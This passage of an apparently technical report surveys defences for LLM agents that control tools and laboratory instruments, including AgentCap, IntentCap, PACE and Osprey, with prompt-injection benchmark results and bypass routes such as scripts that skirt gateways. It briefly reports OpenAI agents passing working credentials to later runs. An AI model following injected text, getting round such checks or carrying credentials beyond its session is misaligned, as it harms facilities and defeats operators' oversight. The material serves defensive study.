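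At the microscope, the tray number would be a sensitive argument. The engine would reject a request for tray 14 if the number came only from a technician's note. Matching is probably less reliable for small numbers than for names or account details, because a request may contain an unrelated "14", such as part of a date. A structured form with a separate box for the tray would avoid this.

With the five-image token, the facility would also have to check the arguments of every call. AgentCap's token has no field for arguments, since the engine checks them when it issues the token. That works when each call gets its own token, as in the published tests. But if one token covered five calls and the facility didn't repeat the check, the agent could photograph tray 4 once and tray 14 four times.

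### How AgentCap performed

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested two models on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 attacks designed to harm the user directly or steal data. They compared each model with and without AgentCap on the same tasks and attacks.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AgentCap | Attack success with AgentCap | Usefulness lost when there was no attack |
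|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 5.9 points |

AgentCap also did better than Progent, an earlier system in which the model writes its own rules for each task. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the agent completed 78% of ordinary tasks with AgentCap and 68% with Progent. Progent's rules often allowed only the argument values the model had predicted, so they blocked legitimate calls.

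Each figure comes from a single run, and both sets of attacks are older than AgentCap, so neither was designed to get around it. Even zero successes in 949 runs would be consistent with a true success rate of about 0.4% against the same attacks.

Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o only required the agent to write a misleading answer, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others used an argument not marked as sensitive in the policy, or a data field not marked as untrusted. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao attribute these last two kinds to gaps in the policy rather than failures of enforcement. The distinction is fair, but AgentCap depends on the policy, so an operator who deploys it is still exposed to those gaps.

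Issuing a token and verifying it each took less than a tenth of a millisecond, which is negligible compared with the time a microscope needs to focus.

### Keeping risky tools out of sight

AgentCap rejects a bad call after the model has proposed it, whereas Iyer and Babu's method hides risky tools so that the model cannot propose the call.

The method gives every tool a low, medium or high risk level. Tools that only read are low risk, those that make reversible changes are medium, and those that take irreversible or externally visible actions are high. When two people disagreed about a tool's level, the higher one applied. The software then looks for a sequence of tools that reaches the user's goal, with a penalty for each risky step, and shows the model only the next tool in that sequence.

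In a test library of 100 tools, an agent that could see every tool had 26 medium- or high-risk tools available at each step. With the method, it had 0.18 on average. Iyer and Babu used a simulated agent that obeyed every injected order it could. All the attacks succeeded when the agent could see every tool, 25% succeeded when a filter showed only the tools the task needed but ignored risk, and none succeeded with the full method. When the penalty was too small, half of the tasks that legitimately needed a risky tool failed.

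Tallam and Miller suggest a related scheme for CaMeL that varies the check with the risk. Reading open data would need only a basic check, changes to the user's own files might need a quick confirmation, and irreversible actions would need full checks and strong approval. They expect this to reduce approval prompts. A laboratory could similarly require a basic check to read a temperature log, a quick confirmation to move a stage, and full checks and strong approval to expose a fragile crystal. Fixed risk levels have limits, though, because moving a stage is harmless when it is empty but may not be when a sample sits close to the lens.

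### IntentCap: leases that can only narrow

AgentCap's policies are fixed before the task begins, but a researcher's needs change with every request. IntentCap lets a language model draft the permission for each task and has an ordinary program check the draft. The resulting permission, called a lease, covers one operation and has a budget and an expiry time (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026, *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*).

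The program accepts each part of a lease only from its proper source. In the microscope example, the instrument, the tray and the number of images would come from the researcher's request, the order of the steps from a written procedure, and the form of the call from the tool's description. Earlier results could supply measurements but not a new instrument. If the draft lease named microscope 2, the program would refuse it because no words in the request specified that instrument.

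A lease can only narrow what the user approved. If the researcher allowed five images in an hour, the model may draft a lease for three images in ten minutes, but not for six images. An agent that hands part of the work to another agent must narrow the lease again. If the model that drafts the lease is hijacked, it can therefore make the task fail or waste the images, but it can't add an instrument.

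Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four benchmarks, and IntentCap accepted no unsafe ones. It also passed 2,554 of 2,556 checks on harmless actions. When the team treated all the sources as equally trusted, the checker accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events (94%) that it should have refused, which is good evidence for keeping the sources separate.

The replay test is weaker evidence about a working agent, because a replayed event doesn't react to a refusal. A live agent may try something else, and an attacker may try to disguise the source of a piece of text. Zheng and colleagues leave it to future work to study attack success in complete runs, attacks that adapt to the defence, and delays.

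### PACE: tracing what influenced a call

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) records how data moves through a task as a graph. Each document, value, tool call and file is a node, and arrows show which nodes were inputs to others. Before a call runs, PACE checks the graph for a path from untrusted or secret data to an unsafe effect. If it finds one, it looks for a way to break the path, which in practice usually means blocking the call.

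PACE also works out the effects of the call and compares them with what the user's authenticated request allows, including the resource, the budget and the expiry time. If the technician's note led the agent to ask for tray 14, the path check could link the request to the note, and the effect check would show that the researcher had approved only tray 4.

Tracing is hardest where the data passes through the model. PACE recognises exact copies and some simple encodings, but it can fail to trace data that the model has paraphrased or used in a calculation. If the note contained "the tray after thirteen", the model could output 14, and PACE would have no record that the number came from the note.

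Li, Wang and colleagues tested three models on eight benchmarks, against defences that included CaMeL, Progent and several detectors of injected text. The table gives the lowest and highest attack success among the three models, using the worst group of attacks for each.

| Benchmark | What it covers | No defence | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Office, banking and travel tasks | 48.0–100% | 0–8.1% |
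| AgentDyn | Tasks in changing environments | 19.5–32.5% | 0–0.1% |
| ASB | Attacks through prompts, tools and memory | 74.1–88.5% | 0.4–10.5% |
| WASP | Tasks on websites | 4.8–19.1% | 0–7.1% |
| InjecAgent, enhanced attacks | Direct harm and data theft | 50.5–79.1% | 0–30.8% |
| MCPTox | Poisoned tool descriptions | 32.5–86.9% | 0–2.7% |
| PASB | A personal agent on the user's computer | 85.0–97.5% | 0–5.0% |
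| MSB | Attacks through MCP tools | 38.8–100% | 2.5–3.8% |

PACE had the lowest attack success in 62 of 79 comparisons by attack group and model, and tied for the lowest in 14. Usefulness fell by at most three points compared with an undefended agent. In a smaller test, the attacker could adapt to the defence over up to 50 attempts per target. The attacker succeeded on 21 of 30 targets without PACE and on none with it, although 30 targets are too few to rule out a true success rate with PACE as high as 11%.

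In the same study, CaMeL's worst-group attack success on AgentDojo was 0.3% with one model but 28% and 36% with the other two, whereas *SecureClaw* recorded no successful attacks on CaMeL and Peters-Gill and colleagues recorded almost none. A difference that large probably comes from how each team adapted CaMeL. Comparisons within one study are more reliable than comparisons between studies, but they still depend on how well the team ran its competitors' software.

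In another experiment, Li, Wang and colleagues turned parts of PACE on and off across 1,167 cases, using one model. On the AgentDojo cases, path tracing alone stopped every attack but cut usefulness from 77% to 14%. The effect check alone also stopped every attack and left usefulness at 65%, while the full system reached 67%. They acknowledge that the full system showed no security benefit over a simpler version. On the AgentDyn cases, usefulness fell from 67% to 33%, so the three-point limit did not hold there. They note that this subset has a different mix of tasks from the full benchmarks.

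The mathematical guarantees apply to a stricter version of PACE than the one tested. The tested version can restore a call that the path check blocked if the effect check approves it, which makes the agent more useful but leaves the traced path open. Facilities may want to build the effect check first, because a clear record of what the researcher approved seems to provide most of the benefit.

### Who writes the policy

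AgentCap was tested with a policy written by hand for each group of tasks. No policy matched the wording of particular attacks, and none changed once testing began, so the tests were fair in that respect. But the policy writers had seen the tool descriptions and the users' tasks. A laboratory would have to write its policies before knowing what users will request, so those policies would probably block more legitimate work or leave more gaps.

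Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao reply that people can at least review a written policy. They built an analyser that compares every pair of permissions before deployment. In a customer-service policy with eight permissions, it found one that no agent could obtain because its requirements contradicted each other. But it can't detect whether the policy's author trusted the wrong source. At a laboratory, someone who knows the instrument and the forms its data comes in should judge that. Tallam and Miller expect organisations with hundreds of tools to accumulate duplicated and inconsistent rules unless they manage the rules centrally.

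A language model could save much of this labour, but the results depend on how it is used. In Progent, the model that carries out the task also writes the rules, and these blocked more legitimate work than AgentCap's did. IntentCap is safer in principle because a mistaken draft can't exceed the user's approval. Its weak point is that the approval must be readable by a program. The checker can enforce a firm limit if a researcher ticks a box for microscope 1 and enters the number 5, but it can enforce very little if the approval says "Use whichever microscope is free".

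### Permitted actions that combine badly

An agent can hold a valid token for each action and still cause harm by combining the actions. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a confidential document, summarises it and sends the summary outside the organisation, passing each tool's own check. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) points out that this can happen without an attacker, because combined permissions can allow more than any single policy was meant to grant.

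ChainCaps attaches a list of permitted destinations to each piece of data. When a tool combines two pieces, the result may go only to destinations on both lists. For example, if one laboratory's images may go to its own cluster or a joint folder, and another's may go to a different cluster or the same folder, a table that merges them may go only to the joint folder. This works for data that visibly passes through ChainCaps' checkpoint, provided the tool descriptions are accurate. ChainCaps does not track the physical state of equipment.

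AgentCap can prevent an agent from holding two particular permissions in the same session. Suppose three furnaces share a cooling system that can serve any two of them but not all three. AgentCap turns a rule about three permissions into rules about each pair, so the facility would have to limit the agent to one furnace at a time or risk overloading the cooling system. An interlock that measures the cooling water would be a simpler solution.

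AgentCap's analyser can list pairs of permissions in advance, but someone still has to decide which are dangerous. The larger of the two policies it analysed had 55 pairs, compared with 2,400 crossing pairs in the earlier three-facility example.

Checking each agent separately can't guarantee that a system of several agents is safe, however careful the checks are. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents, each unable to reach a forbidden result alone, can sometimes reach it by combining their abilities. The proof assumes only that the result requires two abilities at once and that each agent has a different one.

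### Missing tests: instruments and institutions

None of these evaluations controlled laboratory equipment. The closest is AssetOpsBench, in which agents answer questions about industrial machines, such as which chiller sensors could reveal an overheating compressor. Peters-Gill and colleagues used 112 of its tasks to measure usefulness without attacks. Running ordinary CaMeL in each agent cut the completion rate by 21.6 points on average, and multi-CaMeL cut it by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, the corresponding losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

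In that test, when an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates, it sometimes returned data for a different machine or period, and the coordinator continued with its fixed plan. If the same failure happened with laboratory samples instead of chillers, the system would report a result for the wrong sample, even though every token was valid.

An instrument's state can also change while a token is valid. A researcher may swap the sample at 10:30, but the five-image token remains valid until 11:00, and AgentCap does not check what is on the stage. A gateway may also miss some of a call's effects. *AGATE* (2026) notes that a check at the tool can cover the proposed call but not the effects that later programs or remote services produce. An instrument controller with its own command queue is one such program.

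The evaluations did not cover work across several institutions either. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao list secure delegation between separately run agents and tool servers as future work, and Li, Wang and colleagues list running PACE reliably across distributed systems. Multi-CaMeL assumes a single user at the top of a tree of agents, but a project with three laboratories may have three principal investigators and no one with authority over all of them.

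Until someone tests such an arrangement, separate policy engines are the safer choice, for the same reasons as at the Genesis laboratories. If each laboratory accepts only tokens signed by its own engine, a stolen token or signing key won't work at the others. But neither engine has access to the other's tokens, so neither could detect a harmful combination of permissions split between the sites. The laboratories could share records of the permissions they have issued without sharing keys, but they would first have to agree on which combinations to look for.

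## The Advanced Photon Source: permissions for instruments and for the accelerator

Agents already operate real instruments at the Advanced Photon Source (APS), an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. The tests of the token systems included no instruments. At the APS, electrons circle a storage ring and give off X-rays, which go to experimental stations called beamlines. Each beamline has its own motors, detectors and visiting scientists, but they all depend on the same ring.

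*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the APS connects agents to its beamlines and its accelerator. Beamlines are separate instruments, so staff can give each one its own tools and permissions. The accelerator has a single control system, so staff limit what an agent may change instead of isolating part of the machine. Some of the design is in daily use, and some is still only recommended.

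### One scan request at beamline 26-ID

The 26-ID beamline has a nanoprobe, an instrument that scans samples with a very narrow X-ray beam. In one session, a scientist had overview images of a patterned device crossed by a diagonal boundary, and asked the agent to start a fine scan around the boundary's centre. The agent fitted a line to the boundary, estimated that the centre was at about x = 1000 and y = −2624, and made a single tool call with those coordinates.

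The call went from the agent program to a tool server on another computer, then through the control software to the instrument. Du and colleagues recommend a check at every layer:

| Layer | What it does with the request | Recommended check |
|---|---|---|
| Agent program | Turns the sentence into one tool call | Log the call, and ask a person to approve consequential or irreversible actions |
| Tool server | Runs the fixed steps of a fine scan | Accept only listed tools, and refuse values outside set limits |
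| Control layer | Sends commands to motors and detectors | Refuse channels the task doesn't need and callers that don't hold the instrument's lock |
| Instrument | Moves the sample and records data | Enforce travel limits and interlocks in firmware |

The description of the session doesn't list which checks were active that day, so the table shows the design rather than what happened. Each layer should work regardless of what the model does, and a request outside the permitted range should fail closed before it reaches the hardware.

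The agent doesn't need the internet for any of this. Computers that control instruments are usually on an isolated private network, and Du and colleagues advise using a language model available inside it, such as Argonne's own service, Argo.

26-ID does have one route to the outside, which it uses to find the outline of a sample. It sends images through a computer on the public network to a model at Argonne's supercomputing centre, and the beamline's tool server picks up the results from shared storage. A fault on the outside computer could give the agent a wrong outline, which might lead it to scan the wrong place. The shared storage plays the same role as the shared folder in the three-facility example, although here it should carry only image results, and the limits on the scan still apply.

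### A gateway that is read-only by default

Many accelerators and X-ray facilities use EPICS, control software that gives every setting and reading a named channel. One channel might hold a motor's target position and another its actual position. Facilities have long put gateways between these channels and the programs that use them. *Gateway Users Guide* (Evans, 2005) explains that a gateway lets many programs share one connection to a channel and adds access rules beyond those of the computer that hosts the channel. The gateway typically runs on a machine with several network cards, so the programs and the channels can be on different networks.

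Du and colleagues propose a separate gateway for agents. It would offer a named subset of channels, all read-only by default, and accept writes only on those that a particular workflow requires. An agent that focuses the X-ray beam could move the lens and read the sample's temperature, but any attempt to change the temperature would fail.

They consider this the most robust place to separate reading from writing, because the rule applies to every agent program, tool server and script on the agent's side. Changing the agent's code cannot remove the rule. The gateway can also log agent traffic and limit its rate without slowing down other users.

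All of this depends on the gateway being the agent's only route to the instrument controls. The same paper recommends, for simplicity, running the agent on a computer with direct access to those controls. Taken literally, that would let the agent's computer bypass the gateway. A facility that wants both this setup and the gateway would have to block every other route from that computer to the controls, then test the block from that computer.

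As described, the gateway also controls access by channel, so it would forward a harmful value to a permitted channel. Limits on travel, speed, acceleration and exposure belong in firmware or the control software where possible, and otherwise in the tool server's fixed code. So do rules against dangerous combinations, such as a detector in the beam with the shutter open at full intensity.

### Narrow tools and the code that could bypass them

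Du and colleagues advise against giving an agent raw commands. Taking an image requires moving motors, operating a shutter and collecting data from a detector in the right order, and an agent with a separate tool for each step could get the order wrong. With a single "acquire image" tool, the agent supplies the locations and fixed code does the rest. The tool's name should include its beamline, as in "aps2idd.acquire_image", so that an agent connected to two beamlines doesn't confuse their tools.

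Written procedures, which the APS calls skills, explain how to combine the tools. One skill, for example, covers focusing the lens at 26-ID. A skill may include a script, but the script should call the same access-controlled tools as the agent does and never open its own connection to the controls.

The example tool set at 26-ID shows why that rule needs enforcement. Four of its five tools (coarse scan, fine scan, image segmentation and image display) each do one narrow job. The fifth, "execute Python code", can act on anything its code can reach, which on an open network could include the motors.

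The recommended remedy is to run the code under an account with no special privileges, in a sandbox that contains only the files the task needs. On Linux, Bubblewrap can build such a sandbox, with the experiment's input files read-only and one writable folder for results. The sandbox should also limit memory and computing time, and allow network connections only to approved services. Someone has to review its configuration as carefully as any other security code, because access to one unnecessary folder or control socket can undo the confinement.

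Credentials should stay in the tool server or service that uses them. The agent requests a scan, and the tool server logs in to the control system. A hijacked agent can still request harmful scans while it is connected, but it has no password to copy, so its access ends with the connection. An agent that holds credentials can pass them on, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they passed working credentials to later runs.

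### A lock, a queue and two gaps

A sandbox doesn't stop two legitimate programs from moving the same motor at once. An agent might start a scan while a scientist adjusts the sample from a control panel, and each would spoil the other's work or cause worse harm. Du and colleagues recommend one lock per instrument, shared by agents, control panels, notebooks and scripts. Only the program that holds the lock may change anything. The lock should record its owner, expire safely if the owner crashes, and let an operator take it back at any time. A log should also record each action's caller, tool, values, result and lock state.

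The lock has to sit at a point that every program's commands pass through. A lock only inside the agent program would keep that agent from issuing two commands at once, but it would not block commands from the scientist at the control panel.

The closest thing in use is the Bluesky Queue Server, which executes one operation at a time. Dozens of APS beamlines describe their devices and scans in a common format and can run them through this server. A small tool server called BAIT MCP connects agents to the queue. It has no direct connection to the instrument, and by default it accepts requests only from programs on the same computer.

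BAIT MCP handles reading and writing differently. A request to read a motor's position runs in the background, so the agent can check on a scan in progress. A request to move the motor needs the single slot in which scans run. That slot is full during a scan, so the Queue Server refuses the request regardless of the model's judgement.

Du and colleagues note that the queue can reject only requests that pass through it, so it cannot stop an operator from moving a motor by hand or a second program from sending commands directly to EPICS. They also note that BAIT MCP assumes the queue is the instrument's only controller.

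The other limit is that BAIT MCP has no step for human approval. Its tools for setting a device and running a scan act as soon as the agent calls them, provided the slot is free. The designers left approval to the agent program because that is where the operator is, and because separate rules in every tool server would soon become inconsistent. That is reasonable, but an agent program without an approval step "will actuate hardware without review". A beamline that switches to a new agent program could lose its approvals without changing anything on the instrument side. The tool server would be safer if it refused any agent program that staff haven't registered as having an approval step.

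### Five specialists and 60 tools

APEXA, an assistant for experiments that map the crystal grains inside metals and similar materials, has 60 tools on three servers. One handles files, one runs the analysis software and one controls motors. Five specialist agents handle calibration, analysis, knowledge, motors and visualisation, and each gets only the tools for its own job. An ordinary program uses the keywords in each request to pick the specialist.

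The motor specialist therefore has no tool for overwriting files or starting long analyses. Du and colleagues call this "safety-by-construction rather than safety-by-prompting".

The size of each specialist's tool list isn't reported. A single agent with 60 tools could call two different tools in 3,540 possible sequences. If those tools were split evenly among five specialists, each would have 12 tools and 132 possible sequences, few enough for a person to review.

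This protection is weaker than five separate logins would be. APEXA applies the limits in its own tool lists, and the description doesn't include a second check at the tool servers. A fault in the program that manages the lists could expose all 60 tools. Specialists can also influence each other through their results. If the calibration specialist reports a wrong detector distance, the motor specialist may move the detector to match, using only the tools it is allowed to use.

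### Shared access without shared authority

Some problems cross these divisions. Suppose data from several beamlines stops reaching the storage system. The fault could be in the beamline computers, the network or the storage system, each of which is run by a different team. An agent with read-only access to all three would find the fault faster than three people comparing their findings.

Du and colleagues propose a common interface for such work under the principle "Unify access without conflating authority". Agents would find tools and submit requests in the same way everywhere, while each system kept its own permissions and the right to refuse. They divide the responsibilities as follows:

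| Component | What it does | What it must not do |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Interprets the task, investigates and proposes a plan | Authorise an action or certify that it is finished |
| Orchestrator, which assigns work to agents | Keeps track of tasks, budgets and handoffs | Give an agent more permissions by delegating to it |
| Adapters and execution services | Check requests, enforce local permissions and report results | Override the instrument's own controllers and safety systems |
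| Shared memory | Keeps evidence, past events and reviewed procedures | Stand in for live readings, execution records or current approval |

The last row matters most for agents that work over weeks. An agent may find a note saying that last Tuesday an operator approved opening a valve. In this design, the note only records a past approval, and the valve's own system must have a current approval for that valve and that change. A per-call token like those AgentCap issues could carry this approval.

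In the storage example, the agent could conclude that someone had changed an access setting on the storage system and propose changing it back. The storage team would approve and make the change, and a separate test would confirm that data was flowing again. Du and colleagues present this as an illustration and have not built the facility-wide system.

Much of the beamline design is at a similar stage:

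| Part of the beamline design | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agent program and tool server on separate computers | In use at 26-ID |
| Queue that refuses changes during a scan | In use through BAIT MCP |
| Separate tool lists for five specialists | In use in APEXA |
| Chat assistant that drafts scans for a person to review | Under development for three sectors |
| Read-only gateway for agents | Recommended |
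| One lock for every program that can move an instrument | Recommended; the queue covers its own requests |
| Unprivileged accounts and sandboxes | Recommended |
| Common interface across the facility | Recommended |

Most of the safeguards in use also make agents more convenient. A queue prevents ruined scans, and short tool lists help a model choose the right tool. The gateway and the sandbox bring little everyday benefit, which may be why they are taking longer to put in place.

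### The user's login as the limit

The Advanced Light Source (ALS), Berkeley Lab's X-ray facility in California, is testing a different arrangement at one beamline. *Lightfall* (Pandolfi, Guenzing and colleagues, 2026) describes a control platform that gives people, scripts and agents the same interface to every device, scan and control panel. When staff install a new panel, the agent can use it immediately.

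The agent's tools depend on the user's login token. In a staff session, it can set devices and abort scans, which it can't do for an ordinary user. Motor moves above a set distance need a "yes" in the chat. Scientists can also connect an agent from their own computer. Lightfall asks the user to approve the connection and then sends the outside program the user's session tokens, which work until the session ends.

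This design is much simpler than maintaining a gateway and a tool list for each workflow. But the agent's permissions are as broad as its user's and grow with every new panel. The design also sends session tokens to an outside program instead of keeping credentials with the service that needs them. Any damage should stay within one beamline and one session, as long as no other system accepts the tokens.

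A login can't catch some of the mistakes an agent makes when the user is allowed to use the equipment. In a May 2026 session, an authorized scientist asked the agent to build a control panel for moving samples between two vacuum chambers. The agent had to match the scientist's names for the motors to the names in the system. It flagged one match as uncertain but got another wrong without any warning. The scientist noticed and corrected both.

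Pandolfi and colleagues state that the agent and its confirmations are not safety systems. Device controllers and independent hardware protect the equipment and the staff, and refuse unsafe commands from any source. They would not stop the agent from moving the wrong motor if the move itself were safe.

About 100 people from American and European facilities discussed these questions at Berkeley Lab in January 2026. *Agentic AI for User Facilities* (Hellert, Abramov and colleagues, 2026) reports a consensus that agents should have read-only access by default and need a person's approval to change anything. Participants also wanted an agent to have a subset of its user's permissions, limited to the user's scheduled time on the instrument. Lightfall's rules come close to that, though a session may last longer than the task.

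Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions is less effective when that person can't judge them. The participants were concerned about visiting users with minimal training who run experiments outside normal hours. Such a user may not know whether a proposed motor position is sensible, so a facility might reasonably allow fewer agent actions at night than during the day.

### An accelerator with one control system

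The accelerator has no divisions like those between beamlines. The APS runs its storage ring and the machines that feed it from a single control system with a few million channels. Du and colleagues find no natural boundary for dividing the tools or the approval rules. *AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex* (2026) reports that a single control system also manages all the accelerators at Fermilab, near Chicago.

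Splitting the accelerator's control system into several networks would help less than it does on the beamlines, because the accelerator's parts all act on the same electron beam. A magnet on one side of the ring can shift the beam on the other side. An agent with write access to that magnet could disturb every experiment in the building without sending anything to the experiments' own networks.

At the ALS, for example, any interruption of the beam lasts at least half an hour and sometimes several hours. The ALS has more than 40 beamlines. If 40 were running, they would lose a total of 20 hours of measurement in the shortest interruption.

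The APS therefore limits what agents can write to the machine instead of dividing the machine. Agents there mostly read data, and they may write only to listed channels and within set limits. They work through Osprey, software from Berkeley Lab that runs a general-purpose coding agent in an accelerator control room with checks on its actions.

Reichel, who covered the January workshop for Berkeley Lab, writes that the Genesis Mission's accelerator team planned to install Osprey at seven laboratories: Argonne, Berkeley, Brookhaven, Fermilab, Jefferson, Oak Ridge and SLAC. *Status of Osprey*, by Hellert, Martino and colleagues, reports that by May 2026 it was in use at seven of the Department of Energy's accelerator facilities. The facilities share the software, but each keeps its own configuration.

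### Osprey's write gate

Osprey's *Architecture Overview* follows a small change from request to magnet. An operator asks for 0.5 amperes more current in a corrector, a magnet that steers the beam, in sector 3. A helper agent looks up the channel's name. The main agent reads the present value, 1.2 amperes, and asks to write 1.7. Three checks then run before the tool server receives the call:

1. **Kill switch.** If the facility has switched off writing, the request stops here.
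2. **Limits.** A database holds the lowest and highest permitted value for the channel, the largest permitted step, and whether anyone may write to it at all.
3. **Approval.** The operator sees the exact channel and value, and accepts or rejects the change.

The connector, the component that talks to the control system, validates the limits again and confirms the write.

Writing is off unless a facility turns it on, according to Osprey's *Add a Connector*. The example configuration blocks every channel missing from the database, and reading and writing can go through separate gateways. In one sample entry, a motor is allowed to move between −100 and 100 in steps of at most 2, so an agent would need at least 100 writes to move it the full range. An operator would have time to notice unless a script sent all 100 in a few seconds, so step limits work best with a limit on the rate of commands.

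A facility can weaken these checks through its settings, which can require approval every time, let the language model decide whether approval is needed, or skip approval entirely. Letting the model decide gives up most of the benefit, because a hijacked or mistaken model would then decide whether anyone checks its work.

Scripts are another weakness because the limits check before the tool server covers only direct writes to a channel. A script must still pass the kill switch and the approval step, and the connector enforces the limits if the script writes through it. Hellert and colleagues describe further protection for code. A program screens it for risky patterns, a person reviews it, and it then runs in a container, a type of sandbox, with a controlled network connection to the machine. The controlled connection is probably the most important protection for a script, because it still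 applies when the screening and the reviewer both miss something.

### An experiment from one request

The best-known result with Osprey comes from the ALS. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2026) describes the first multistage experiment that an agent carried out on a working synchrotron.

The experiment concerned insertion devices, rows of magnets on either side of the beam that make it produce brighter X-rays. Staff adjust them by changing the gap between the rows. The user wanted to know whether the beam's size showed hysteresis, meaning that it depended on whether the gap had been opening or closing as well as on the current gap.

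A short written request set out the whole procedure. The agent was to find each device's largest and smallest gap over the past three days, then move the device from one to the other and back. It was to use 30 gap settings, wait five seconds after each move, and measure the beam five times in one second. That comes to about six minutes per device, plus the time it takes to move the magnets.

The ALS has more than 230,000 channels, and the system found the ones it needed in a database of about 10,000 key channels. It then retrieved the past values, wrote a script, ran it and plotted the results. An operator had to approve any writes to the control system. The measurements took about an hour and showed no significant hysteresis, as the physicists had expected.

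Preparation took a few minutes instead of the several hours an expert typically needs to write and debug the scripts. Hellert and colleagues call this a speedup of two orders of magnitude. That is generous, since going from four hours to four minutes would be a factor of 60, and they give no timed comparison with an expert. The measurement still took an hour, so the whole job became perhaps five times faster. That is still a large saving for a task that staff do too rarely to have a ready-made program.

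The experiment shows that an agent can do useful work on an accelerator with an operator's approval. It didn't test containment, because nobody tried to hijack the agent and the paper reports no request that the limits blocked. The software has changed since the experiment. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes the earlier design, in which a planner produced a complete plan for inspection before any tool ran. Osprey's developers have replaced that planner with a commercial coding agent and redesigned the checks around it.

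The requested range came from the past three days, so the agent only moved each device between gaps at which the accelerator had recently run. A facility could make this safeguard a rule for new scripts and require an expert's approval for any wider range.

Approving a script is harder than approving a change to a single magnet. For a magnet, the operator in sector 3 compares two numbers. At the ALS, one approved script could make 60 settings on every device, and the reviewer had to understand the code to know what those settings would be. Chemistry laboratories have the same problem when a person approves a whole campaign of experiments at once.

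### Protection on a machine that cannot be divided

Read-only access is the strongest protection left, and it limits an agent's usefulness less than one might expect. Neither of two recent diagnostic jobs required the agent to change a setting. At the APS, an agent searched two years of records to find which beam position monitors kept dropping out, and staff will repair the worst ones in the next maintenance period. At Fermilab, Osprey compared old logbook entries with live readings and found within minutes that an earlier explanation of a problem no longer matched the machine's behavior.

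Some diagnostics need a small action. To trace a 60 Hz wobble in the beam, the APS agent had to trigger a fast recording of the power supplies. It found that one supply had a much stronger signal than the others, and staff will inspect it. A facility can allow an agent to trigger the recording and still forbid it to change the supplies.

When an agent needs write access, having it run a tested routine is safer than letting it run new code. The APS lets an agent measure beam quality in the injector, which feeds the ring. The agent chooses the settings and starts an existing program that runs the magnets through a fixed sequence. A hijacked agent could start the measurement at a bad time or with poor settings, but it couldn't use this tool to run the magnets through a new sequence.

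Staff can also divide access by user and by time. The ALS runs several copies of Osprey in parallel containers with different rights, so someone who only needs to study old data doesn't get a copy that can write. Osprey also has a single switch for all writing, so a control room could turn writing on for an approved measurement and off afterwards. An agent hijacked at any other time could read but not write.

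A list of permitted channels reduces the number of things an agent can change from millions to perhaps a few dozen, but changing a single listed magnet may still affect the whole ring. Limits on individual channels also don't rule out harmful combinations of settings. Ten magnets that can each be set to low, medium or high have 59,049 combinations, and some may steer the beam badly even though every value is within its limit. The accelerator's independent protection systems have to catch those.

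Running several agents at once would add another problem, because the accelerator has no equivalent of the beamline queue and Osprey does not yet decide between agents that try to use the same subsystem. Du and colleagues say this hasn't mattered in practice because so few agents are allowed to write, but that it will as agents become more independent and numerous. It would be sensible to solve this before adding channels to the list, because two agents could each correct for the other's changes and make the beam steadily worse.

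### Whether a tool hub concentrates risk

The APS also plans a central hub for tools and skills. It would cover instrument control, data analysis, facility records and supercomputing, so that a procedure developed at one beamline could be used at another. Whether the hub concentrates risk depends mostly on what passes through it.

The first version would be a catalogue, a website inside Argonne's network that links to a separate code repository for each tool. Every entry would point to one fixed version of the code. To change it, someone would have to sign in with an Argonne account and get an administrator's approval after a review.

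Fixed versions protect against an attacker who quietly alters a popular tool, but not against a flaw that the reviewer missed. Such a flaw would reach every beamline that installed that version, and there could be many, because dozens already have the common format that lets one tool server work for all of them. But they would also share one repair, and without a catalogue each beamline would probably run its own unreviewed copy. A reviewed catalogue therefore seems safer than none, provided the hub keeps a list of who has installed what.

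The plan to let agents download, install and deploy tools from the website, as well as search for them, deserves more caution. An agent that can add to its own tools could undo a limited tool list, such as the one for APEXA's motor specialist. The administrator would check that a tool is sound, but not whether a given agent should have it. Agents could search the catalogue freely while a person at the beamline decides what to install.

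A hub that relayed live requests would be a much greater risk. If it held credentials for every beamline, anyone who took it over could use all of them, much as OpenAI's agents used the package service that connected their sandboxes. Du and colleagues limit this risk by keeping the catalogue separate from the system that would carry requests, and by leaving permissions with each instrument. They would introduce the request system in stages, first providing read-only information, then adding proposals for people to review, and only later allowing selected procedures to run. In that design, an intruder who controlled the hub could send requests to every beamline, but each beamline could still refuse them.

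The same caution applies to sharing tools between laboratories. The January workshop called for shared tool registries across the Department of Energy's facilities, with sandboxes for testing. Hellert and colleagues call permission for agents that work at several facilities over long periods a key unsolved challenge. Sharing tools is easier than solving permissions, so laboratories will be tempted to do it first.

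At the APS, the key boundary is between the beamlines and the accelerator. The facility intends to connect the two catalogues and eventually give beamline users control over a few accelerator settings, such as a small local shift in the path of the beam. For diagnostics, Du and colleagues want a beamline's agent to be able to read accelerator data but not write to the accelerator. Local shifts would need further safeguards, because an agent hijacked at one beamline could then affect the beam that the others share. The beamline's agent should hold no accelerator credential and send each request to the accelerator's own write gate, where the control room's limits apply.

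## Chemistry and physics laboratories that check each agent request

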